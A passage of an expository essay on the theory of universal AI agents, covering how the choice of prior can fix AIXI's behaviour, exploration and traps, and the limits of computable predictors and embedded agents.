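Ortega's imitator could keep a wrong hypothesis forever if its teacher never gave a demonstration after a certain cue, because no observation then counted against it. AIXI can get stuck in the same way without a teacher, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, and its prior can lead it to avoid the actions whose results would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter built universal priors that have this effect, and concluded that AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine in a way that experience may never correct.

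### Why evidence corrects a predictor but not always an agent

A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so a hypothesis that predicts badly keeps losing weight. As Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, different Solomonoff priors therefore converge as the data accumulate.

An agent's prior can keep it from ever seeing the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has never pulled the right one. It considers two hypotheses about the right lever. The "trap" hypothesis, with a weight of 0.9, is that the first pull leads to a reward of 0 at every later step. The "treasure" hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, is that the first pull leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The expected value of pulling right is 0.1, so the agent pulls left. It learns nothing about the right lever by doing so,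 so its weights never change and it pulls left at every step. A second agent with the weights reversed values the right lever at 0.9, pulls it once and learns which hypothesis is true.

If the treasure is real, the first agent loses half the available reward at every step and never finds out. It could learn whether the treasure is real by watching someone else pull the right lever once. Its reasoning is still correct, because pulling left is the best choice given its beliefs, even when it accounts for the value of what it might learn.

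### The indifference prior

The first of the bad priors makes every policy equally good. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares about the first $m$ rewards and nothing afterwards. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal machine $U$ and define a new one, $U'$, whose programs all begin with $m$ extra bits $s_1 \dots s_m$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t}).$$

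The symbol $\oplus$ means that the machine swaps action $a_k$ for the other action wherever $s_k$ is 1. The swaps stop after step $m$. The new machine is still universal, since it can run every program of the old one when the program is preceded by $m$ zeros.

Each program $p$ has $2^m$ versions, one for each string $s$ of swaps, all with the same length and therefore the same weight. Whatever actions the agent takes, varying $s$ produces all $2^m$ possible strings of swapped actions. The mixture's probability for the first $m$ percepts is therefore the same for every sequence of actions. Every policy has the same expected reward, so AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

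A lifetime of two steps shows the problem. Let $p$ describe a world where lever 1 gives a reward and lever 0 doesn't. The agent pulls lever 1 and receives a reward, which rules out the versions of $p$ that swap the first action. But half of the remaining versions swap the second action, so on the second step lever 1 is no more likely to give a reward than lever 0. It is as if somebody tossed a coin before every step to decide whether to swap the labels on the levers. The agent can learn the results of past tosses, but they don't help it predict the next one.

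Leike and Hutter call this prior's construction unnatural because its machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and must be built for one particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer but the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds. Leike and Hutter add that prediction has a similar problem, because Solomonoff's bound allows an error at each of the first $m$ steps when the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits.

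### The dogmatic prior

The second construction is harder to dismiss. It works for infinite lifetimes, and it makes AIXI follow a policy that the designer has chosen.

Take any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small threshold $\varepsilon$. Define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ for as long as the agent's actions agree with $\pi$. After the first action that disagrees, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 at every step, forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the same class of hypotheses as $\xi$. The dogmatic mixture combines the two:

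$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. Every environment that had a positive weight in $\xi$ still has one in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is universal too.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayesian updating therefore leaves their relative weights at 1 to $\varepsilon$, however long the history is. After normalisation, $\nu$ has a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has the rest.

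With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the punishing hypothesis keeps a weight of $1/1.01$, or about 0.990, and the ordinary mixture keeps about 0.0099. Values lie between 0 and 1. If the agent deviates, the punishing hypothesis gives it 0 and the ordinary mixture gives it at most 1, so

$$V(\text{deviate}) \le \frac{1}{1.01}\times 0 + \frac{0.01}{1.01}\times 1 \approx 0.0099 < 0.01.$$

If the agent keeps following $\pi$, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, and the value is that of $\pi$ under $\xi$. As long as this value is above 0.01, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes. This is their Theorem 7.

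The threshold is low enough to permit very poor policies. Let $\pi$ be "always pull the left lever", in a world where the left lever pays 0.02 and the right one pays 1. Provided that $\xi$ never expects less than 0.01 from the left lever, the agent pulls it forever and collects 2 per cent of what it could have had. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI scores 1/3, and a coin would do better. (An agent that cares only about the next reward escapes, because a threat about the future has no hold on it.)

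The change to the prior is small by the standards of prediction, since each environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight. By the dominance argument, reducing the weights of a sequence predictor's hypotheses by that much would add at most $\ln 200$, or about 5.3 nats, to its total log loss over an infinite sequence. The same reduction can make an agent lose nearly all its reward at every step, so AIXI has no invariance theorem.

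### What later rewards can and cannot undo

A designer who has a program for $\pi$ can use the dogmatic prior to make AIXI follow it, without choosing any particular reward or giving any demonstrations. To this extent, the construction supports the view that a general learner can be given any computable behaviour. But the behaviour comes from the prior, which also makes it quite resistant to later training.

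A trainer who takes over the agent with the left-lever dogma may want it to pull right. The trainer sets the reward for the right lever to 1, but the agent never pulls that lever, so it never receives the reward. The trainer might instead truthfully tell the agent that the right lever gives a reward of 1. Both hypotheses assign this message the same probability, because $\nu$ matches $\xi$ up to the first deviation, so the message leaves their weights unchanged. It may raise the right lever's expected reward under $\xi$, but $\xi$ has less than 1 per cent of the weight, so the value of deviating stays below 0.01.

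Cutting the reward for the left lever can get the agent to abandon $\pi$. After enough zero rewards, the expected value under $\xi$ of following $\pi$ falls below 0.01. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$, and the agent has little to lose by trying something else. The designer can make this harder by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the trainer would have to bring that expected value below one billionth.

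So reward can change this agent's behaviour only if it is attached to something the agent already does, because the agent never receives rewards for actions it never takes. The argument assumes that the agent never departs from its optimal action by accident. If a trainer could force the agent to pull the right lever once, any result other than the predicted zero would refute the punishing hypothesis.

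*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof in which every environment has its own punishing copy, so the mixture no longer has to be one of the hypotheses. Dogmatic priors are therefore a problem for Bayesian agents in general whenever their hypotheses include irrecoverable mistakes.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Three corollaries show how far the prior controls AIXI. By Corollary 8, for any computable policy $\pi$ and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from $\pi$'s by less than the margin in every environment, including environments that no computer could simulate. The proof uses discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, rewards after step 459 contribute less than 0.01 to the value. There are only finitely many histories up to that step, and $\pi$ has a positive value under $\xi$ after each of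 them, so a designer can choose $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for all 459 steps.

Corollary 9 drops the requirement that $\pi$ be computable for an agent with a finite lifetime, since any policy over finitely many steps fits in a table. Each of the 128 three-step policies counted earlier is thus the only optimal policy under some universal prior. The indifference prior, by contrast, makes all policies optimal at once.

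Corollary 13 concerns the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score on the intelligence measure if both use the same prior. A version of AIXI that minimises reward gets the lowest. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to this minimum, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one of them. AIXI can therefore be nearly as unintelligent as the measure allows, even though the dogmatic prior is also universal.

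Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior in the measure that scores it. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull left. They add an environment where pulling left first gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives 1 forever, and they put 99 per cent of the prior's weight on it. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. A suitable prior can make any computable policy score close to the maximum, even one that does nothing.

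Some recent descriptions of AIXI therefore seem too generous. *From AGI to ASI* says that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", and Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI "nearly parameter-free". There are good arguments for preferring short programs, but they don't settle which machine to use when measuring length. AIXI does have few parameters, but the choice of machine is enough to select any computable policy.

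Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy has this property if the class of environments contains all computable ones. Suppose that policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes A's choice and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

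AIXI can predict well even when it acts badly. Hutter proved in 2005 that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, a property called *on-policy convergence*. The agent with the left-lever dogma will learn to predict the left lever's reward accurately, because its only false belief is about an action it never takes. An agent can therefore behave in almost any way and still accurately predict the consequences of its behaviour.

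Laurent Orseau proved that these failures don't all come from perverse priors. In Leike's statement of the theorem, no agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments learns to act optimally in all of them. Consider a world with a safe lever that gives a reward of 1/2 and another that starts a long stretch without any reward. If the agent kept trying the second lever forever, on-policy convergence would require its estimate of its future reward at those moments to fall towards zero. But the correct hypothesis never loses weight in this deterministic world, and 1/2 is available under it, so the estimate can't fall below half that hypothesis's prior weight. At some point, therefore, the agent stops exploring for good. Another computable world is identical up to that point, but afterwards the second lever leads to a value of 1. The agent never finds this out,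 so its value stays 1/2 below the best possible.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It holds for every universal prior, so even a perfectly natural machine would not prevent it, though the choice of machine does affect how bad "good enough" can be. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a positive prior probability, which contradicts Orseau's theorem. AIXI's predictions about its own policy do converge under that condition, which is easy to confuse with its behavior becoming optimal.

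### Looking for a natural machine

If bad universal machines cause the worst behaviour, one response is to forbid them, but that requires a test for which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe an unsuccessful attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to derive one from the universal machines themselves. Every universal machine can simulate every other, but the length of the interpreter it needs varies. Müller assigned probabilities to these simulations according to interpreter length. He then looked for a *stationary distribution*, a set of weights for the machines that stays the same when each machine passes its weight on according to these probabilities. Machines that others can simulate with short interpreters would have received high weights, and nobody would have had to choose a reference machine. Müller found that no stationary distribution exists.

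Another test is to accept a reference machine $U$ and require short interpreters between it and any candidate $U'$, in both directions. Leike gives upper bounds for the machines in the proofs:

| Prior | Bits needed to run $U'$ on $U$ | Bits needed to run $U$ on $U'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up |
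| Gödel | $K(U) + K(\text{arithmetic})$ + constant | 0 |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself. For a lifetime of a million steps, the table's bound for running the reference machine on the indifference machine is a million bits. The test excludes the indifference machine because it has no short programs. But the dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 30 with $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, both below the 100 that Hutter considered a reasonable constant. In the other direction, the length depends on how many bits it takes to describe the policy. A strict limit would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas but admit simple ones, such as "always pull the left lever" or "do nothing", and someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

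The last row of the table is a prior that Leike designed to make AIXItl fail. AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, considers only policies that it can prove, in a fixed formal system, never overstate their own value. The machine that defines Leike's prior adds a check to every program, which searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the check never finds one, and the machine gives the same outputs as the original. But Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that any policy on this machine never overstates its value. AIXItl therefore approves no policy, no matter how much time, memory and proof length it has. Comparing the two machines' outputs would not reveal the problem.

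This freedom in the choice of prior also exists outside Solomonoff's framework. A *universal inductor* is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits and refines them as it runs. Its probabilities serve as prices, set so that no trader in a large class of computable ones can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Each inductor's prices converge to a probability measure, and the measures reached this way are *dense* among all probability measures on infinite strings. This means that for any measure, any finite list of questions about finitely many bits, and any margin of error, some universal inductor's limiting probabilities match the measure's to within that margin.

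The proof adds a trader with a very large budget. This trader buys a bet whenever its price is below the desired probability and sells whenever it is above. If the price stayed too low forever, the trader would make unlimited profits in the worlds where the bet pays off. The inductor prevents that, so the price must converge to the desired value. For some measures, however, the inductor's limit cannot agree with the measure on all events at once. If a measure is certain of one sufficiently uncomputable string, every inductor's limit gives that string a probability of zero, no matter how well the limit matches the measure on shorter questions.

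The density result shows that a designer can freely set a predictor's initial opinions on any finite set of questions, even if the predictor must meet a strong requirement of rationality. It doesn't show that those opinions would survive contrary evidence, and it doesn't cover actions. With the dogmatic prior, the agent's choice of action protects the opinion from evidence.

### Worlds that forgive mistakes

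The other way to get an optimality guarantee is to assume more about the world. In a *Markov decision process*, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In an *ergodic* one, the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all finite ergodic Markov decision processes eventually acts optimally, whatever its prior, if its *effective horizon* grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining discounted reward.

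The condition on the horizon matters because exploring a finite ergodic world thoroughly takes a roughly fixed number of steps. If the horizon grows, those steps become a vanishing share of it, and exploration is eventually worthwhile. Under the usual discounting with a constant factor $\gamma$, the horizon doesn't grow. For $\gamma = 0.99$, all but 0.01 of the total discount weight falls within the next 459 steps, whatever the agent's age. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can then trap the agent even in an ergodic world, since a long enough punishment deters it about as much as an eternal one.

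He suggests a discount such as $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the agent becomes more patient as it ages. With the same fraction of 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million. This removes one obstacle, but the agent must also be certain from the start that none of its actions can be irreversible. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, including those with traps of every kind. An agent that ruled out traps would itself have a strong prior, and it would be dangerous in a world that contained them.

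### Adding exploration

AIXI explores to some extent, and *From AGI to ASI* describes it as automatically balancing exploration and exploitation. That balance depends on its prior, though, and the dogmatic prior can reduce exploration to nothing. Two modified agents explore more than expected reward would justify, and both have guarantees that hold for any universal prior.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, normally acts like AIXI. But when it could expect to learn more than a set amount, it spends an entire effective horizon on whatever it expects to teach it most. The average gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, provided that the horizon grows more slowly than time. It has to explore for whole horizons because it can discover some opportunities only after a long sequence of unrewarded steps. It also has to keep exploring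 forever, since the environment might change after its last attempt.

A *Thompson sampling* agent explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current weights, following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then drawing again. Ortega's imitator chose its actions similarly, but copied the program it had drawn. Leike proves that the expected gap between the Thompson sampling agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment in its class, however it discounts.

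His informal explanation divides the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the real world, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict higher rewards than the real world delivers, and they lose weight when the agent acts on them and is disappointed. The rest predict rewards that are too low. Acting on them may teach the agent nothing, which is how a dogma survives. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent still occasionally draws good policies, and these bring better rewards than the pessimistic environments predicted.

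Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a Thompson sampler draws the punishing hypothesis about 100 times out of 101. If it follows each draw for 459 steps, it waits about 46,000 steps on average for a draw from the ordinary mixture, and that draw may not recommend the right lever. Once the agent pulls the right lever and gets a reward, it rules out the punishing hypothesis. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the average wait is a billion draws. The prior can therefore decide what the agent does for longer than anyone will observe it, although it no longer does so in the limit.

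Extra exploration also reduces reward when the prior was right. Leike describes a row of levers in which the first gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the first gives 0.999 and there are 1,000 others. An agent that maximises expected reward always pulls the first lever and forgoes about 1 unit of reward over 1,000 pulls. A Thompson sampler searches for the lever that gives 1, tries about half of the others before finding it, and forgoes about 500 units.

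### Traps

In worlds with irreversible mistakes, exploring can lose the agent all future reward. Leike gives the simplest case, which has two worlds. In one, the left lever leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right lever to 0 forever. In the other, the levers are swapped. The agent has no experience to guide its first pull, and what it learns from that pull comes too late to use. Whichever lever it prefers, it gets 0 forever in one of the worlds, so no learning rule does well in both.

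The guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling hold in such worlds only because they compare the agent's value with the best value still available from its current position. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, all actions are equally bad, so each is optimal. To meet this standard in every environment, an agent must even enter suspected traps, because any of them might contain a reward it would otherwise miss. Leike states the dilemma in a form suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: either the agent ends up in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp will take exploratory actions even when it assigns a very high probability to their being extremely damaging or dangerous.

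Leike shows that the standard regains its ordinary meaning in *recoverable* environments, where even an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time can switch to the optimal policy and lose almost nothing from then on. If the horizon also grows more slowly than time, and the discount declines steadily without reaching zero, the average reward that a Thompson sampler gives up per step goes to zero. But this again assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

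More recent work mostly has a different aim. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, whose authors include Hutter, studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. When such agents interact and their hypotheses include the truth, they converge to a state in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs about the world. This is weaker than acting optimally, because those beliefs may be wrong about things that never happen. Even an AIXI with a dogmatic prior acts optimally according to its own beliefs.

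It would be hard to ask for much more in a world with traps. The belief that keeps an agent on the left lever has the same form as the belief that keeps a person from drinking bleach. Both are untested beliefs that one action has terrible and permanent consequences. People can learn about bleach from others, but an agent can do so only if its prior already connects what others report with what would happen to it. The dogmatic prior removes that connection. No rule based only on the agent's own experience can separate the useful fear from the useless one, because the agent would have to try the action it fears, and both beliefs keep it from doing so.

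## What no computable agent can do

Ortega's imitator and AIXI both rely on a universal mixture that no computer can calculate. A buildable agent must be a program that chooses each action after finitely many steps. Some of the earlier results fail for such agents, and others hold only in a weaker form.

### A failing sequence for every predictor

Take any program $p$ that reads a string of bits and always answers with a guess at the next one. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses it to build a second program, which prints an infinite sequence. The second program runs $p$ on the empty string and prints the opposite of its guess. It then runs $p$ on that one bit, prints the opposite again, and so on:

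$$x_{t+1} = 1 - p(x_{1:t}).$$

The sequence is computable, and $p$ gets every bit of it wrong. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*.

Suppose $p$ first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last bit will repeat. The construction gives 101010…, which many other predictors would learn at once. If $p$ instead guesses each time that the last bit will change, the construction gives 1111…. A program that combines both rules learns both sequences, but the construction gives another sequence that it fails to learn. Guessing at random doesn't help much either. The second program can estimate how likely $p$ is to guess each bit and print the less likely one, so $p$ does no better than a coin toss.

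The same argument shows that Solomonoff's mixture $M$ is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If $M$ were computable, a program could print, at every step, a bit to which $M$ gives a probability of at most one half. After $t$ steps, $M$ would give the whole string a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But dominance guarantees the string at least the fixed weight of the program that prints it, which is $2^{-500}$ for a 500-bit program. For that program, the two bounds contradict each other from the 501st bit onwards. The diagonal argument therefore does not limit Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no program can compute it.

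No learner that is itself a program can learn every computable behaviour, even though every computable sequence has a program that predicts it perfectly, because a program can contain the sequence's own rule. If a teacher's demonstrations always contradicted the learner's predictions, the learner would never learn anything from them, even if the teacher followed a fixed rule. A designer who wanted the behaviour being demonstrated would have to choose a different learner.

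### How long a general predictor must be

A more modest aim is to learn every *simple* sequence. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on it, and he allows unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, he proves that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity at least $n$ minus a constant that doesn't depend on $n$.

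A program can generate the failing sequence of $p$ from a copy of $p$ and a few instructions for running it and flipping its answers, so the sequence's complexity is at most $K(p) + c$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$, its failing sequence must be more complex than $n$, so $K(p) + c > n$.

Predictors of about this length do exist. Legg's contains a number $h$, the count of programs of at most $n$ bits that go on printing forever. At each step the predictor runs all these programs in parallel until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, and then copies one that agrees with the data. For $n = 1{,}000$, writing $h$ down takes about 1,021 bits in his encoding. The designer has to build $h$ in, because no general procedure can work out which programs never stop printing and so calculate $h$ from $n$. Legg also shows that for every $n$ some individual sequence of complexity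 about $n$ defeats all predictors much shorter than $n$ bits, so the extra information that longer predictors have about that sequence must be built in rather than learned from observing it.

Other observations of Legg's considerably weaken the apparent conclusion that no short, elegant program can learn everything of interest. A predictor that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros, although the sequence has a complexity of about a billion. Slightly longer programs learn arbitrary repeating patterns. Short programs can even learn *primitive recursive* sequences, which can be computed by programs that fix how many times each loop repeats before it starts. Nearly all the calculations people do in practice can be written this way. The simple sequences that a short predictor of this kind fails to learn take extremely long to compute.

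Keeping the program short takes more computation. Suppose a predictor runs every program of up to 100 bits, drops any that exceeds a time limit, and predicts whatever the majority of those still consistent with the data predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on any sequence that one of them prints within the limit. But there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ candidates, so a single prediction would take 80 billion years at a trillion candidates a second. Legg notes that his bound also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, so every predictor fails to learn some sequence that takes no longer to compute than the predictor takes to run, apart from the time needed to flip each bit.

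The bound applies to everything the predictor contains at the start, including any data. A short training program that comes with a trillion bits of text counts as a very long predictor if the text can't be compressed much. Legg's theorem is therefore no objection to short learning rules supplied with large amounts of data, but it does limit what those rules could achieve without the data.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) shows that, for any consistent set of axioms and large enough $n$, designers cannot prove of any predictor that it learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, although such predictors exist. A program could search through all proofs from the axioms until it found one that some predictor $p$ learns all these sequences, and then print $p$. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain $n$, which takes roughly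 $\log_2 n$ bits. If the search succeeded, $p$ would have a description of about that length. But by the previous theorem $p$ has a complexity of about $n$, so for large $n$ the search cannot succeed.

Legg and colleagues estimate that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable axioms and machines. They conclude that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Designers can still prove weaker guarantees. For example, they can prove that the majority vote makes at most 100 mistakes, because this guarantee covers only sequences that a program prints in time.

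### Approximations that never announce they are done

No program computes Solomonoff's mixture exactly, but a program can approximate it. To estimate $M(x)$, it runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ prints $x$. The estimate never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$.

Predictions can fall as well as rise as the search continues, because each is a ratio of two such estimates. Suppose the search first finds a 3-bit program that prints $x$ followed by 0. The estimated probability of 0 is then 1. If a 4-bit program prints $x$ followed by 1 after a million steps, the estimate drops to 2/3. The estimate will eventually settle, but an observer cannot tell when it has.

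A function is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops. One can guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but nobody can know whether a "no" is final.

Limit computability is the second level of a hierarchy whose first level contains the computable functions. The second level contains the functions that a computer could calculate with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops. The third requires an oracle for programs that use the first oracle, and so on. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, place Solomonoff's predictions on the second level and argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be no higher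 than that, since ordinary computers can't approximate anything above it.

AIXI's exact choice of action lies no higher than the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The choice is hard to compute because actions can tie. The estimated values of two actions might stand at 0.500 and 0.501, change order many times and converge to the same number, and no finite stage of the calculation would reveal the tie. Leike and Hutter say that AIXI is not limit computable for this reason, but the lower bound they list for AIXI itself excludes only ordinary computability. Their stronger bound is for optimal agents in certain specially constructed environments.

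An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best doesn't need to detect ties, and this version of AIXI is limit computable. If the agent also knows its environment and can compute it, the agent is fully computable, because it only has to add up expected rewards as far as its effective horizon.

This result required a change to AIXI's definition. Hutter's original formula for an infinite lifetime counted only rewards in futures that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and the world continues forever with no further reward. Under the original formula the agent takes the tiny reward, but Leike and Hutter count all rewards, so their agent takes the reward of 1. The paper also shows that under the original formula, on some universal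 machines, even the version with a margin is not limit computable.

Limit computability is still a weak property for an agent that has to act, because the agent must at some point stop calculating and use its current guess. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary program, and the diagonal argument gives a sequence on which it fails. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) judged that all attempts until then to turn these theories into practical methods had produced a mere shadow of the originals.

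### Memorising the ideal agent

Leike and Hutter prove a result that seems to conflict with these limits, namely that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to any policy, including AIXI, on the intelligence measure described earlier. The proof again relies on discounting. The agent follows a lookup table of the ideal policy's actions for the first $k$ steps, with $k$ large enough that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted total remains, and then acts arbitrarily. The table is finite, so a program can store it, and the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy's in every environment.

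As in the earlier count of policies, a table for $k$ steps has $2^k - 1$ entries if there are two possible percepts. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, 22 steps are enough, and with two actions the 4,194,303 entries fit into about half a megabyte. But if there are 256 possible percepts, far fewer than the number of possible small photographs, the table has about $4 \times 10^{50}$ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. For the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99 and 459 steps, the table has about $10^{138}$ entries even with two percepts.

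Besides the table's size, another problem is filling it in, because no general procedure computes AIXI's actions. The theorem shows that a suitable table exists but gives no way to find it, so the behaviour is representable, but nobody has shown that it is learnable.

The table also learns nothing. After step 22 it could pull the left lever forever, whatever happens, and its score would hardly change. A discounted score mostly measures the first few steps, and an agent can do well on those from memory. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Legg's, which concerns what a predictor does in the long run.

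### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Its hypotheses can't include worlds that contain an agent like itself because AIXI is not computable, as Leike and Hutter proved.

Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Another program could then use it to set rewards, giving a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do and 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight $w$. As long as AIXI followed its own policy, on-policy convergence would eventually bring its estimated future reward below $w$. But as in Orseau's proof, the true environment's weight would never fall, so a deviation would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

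An environment can predict an agent and work against it if it contains an opponent who understands the agent well enough. When two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. Neither gives any weight to the environment it actually faces, so the usual proofs that their predictions converge no longer apply. Game theorists say that the agents' beliefs lack a *grain of truth*. Adding environments that are harder to compute to the agents' hypotheses doesn't alone solve the problem, because planning over a larger class can make the agents harder to compute too.

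*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a repair that replaces environments with *universes*, which generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as Ortega's hypotheses do. The repair also uses a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions such as "does this program print 1 with probability above one half?", even when the program itself calls the oracle.

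A diagonal program could query the oracle with this question about itself and do the opposite of what the answer implies, so a definite yes or no would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, the universal agents in the paper give positive weight to universes that contain them, and their predictions of one another are consistent.

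Agents that predict themselves can also act differently from agents that don't. Suppose that two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent defects if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own. An embedded agent cooperates, because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

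The prior supports this reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding an unrelated agent of the same size takes another 1,000. Adding a second copy might take only 20, which would give that universe $2^{980}$ times the weight before any evidence. The agent's inductive bias therefore affects how similar it expects others to be, and so whether it cooperates. Ortega's imitator excludes its own actions from the evidence because they can make an agent confident without giving it new information. The embedded agent accepts that risk and counts its actions as evidence so that it can learn from real similarities.

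Reflective oracles make the theory of ideal agents consistent, but the agents can't be built, because no program can answer every question such an oracle answers. Legg's argument still applies to agents that are programs. An opponent that runs a copy of the agent and does the opposite of what it predicts is only slightly more complex than the agent, and the agent can never learn to predict that opponent.

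### Does structure limit what an agent can learn?

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, draws a much broader conclusion about finite agents that learn without a teacher. He claims that an agent's initial structure limits which goals it can learn *efficiently*, meaning using no more than a set amount of resources. These resources include the energy and time the agent spends exploring, but not computing steps or memory.

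Raj proposes three principles as hypotheses, without proofs. The first is that larger sets of goals require larger agents. The second is that an agent can learn a set of goals efficiently only if it already contains certain information about the environment, which he calls "Microconcepts". An agent that lacks them has to find them by trial and error, as evolution does. The third extends the first to learning, so larger sets of goals may also require larger learners.

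To illustrate the difference in required computation, Raj assumes that the smallest agent able to learn what an average human learns in 25 years has 400 million bits, which is within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome. An evolutionary search that has a billion agents in each generation and finds 30 useful bits at a time would then take about 170 million years to produce it. The result depends heavily on how many bits the search must find at a time. With the same population, his formula would give about 130 billion years for 40 bits and about 250,000 years for 20. He concedes that the smallest algorithm with a human's ability to learn could be much larger or smaller than the genome.

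Legg's theorem supports something like the first principle, but only for predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. It doesn't support the second in general. The short predictors described above learn very complex patterns with no information about the domain, and the majority vote makes at most 100 mistakes on any sequence in its class. The vote needs an impractical amount of computation, but Raj doesn't take that into account. He says it would be interesting to show whether his thesis depends on unlimited computing speed. It apparently does for goals that an agent can learn by watching, because the second principle looks plausible only if the number of computing steps matters.

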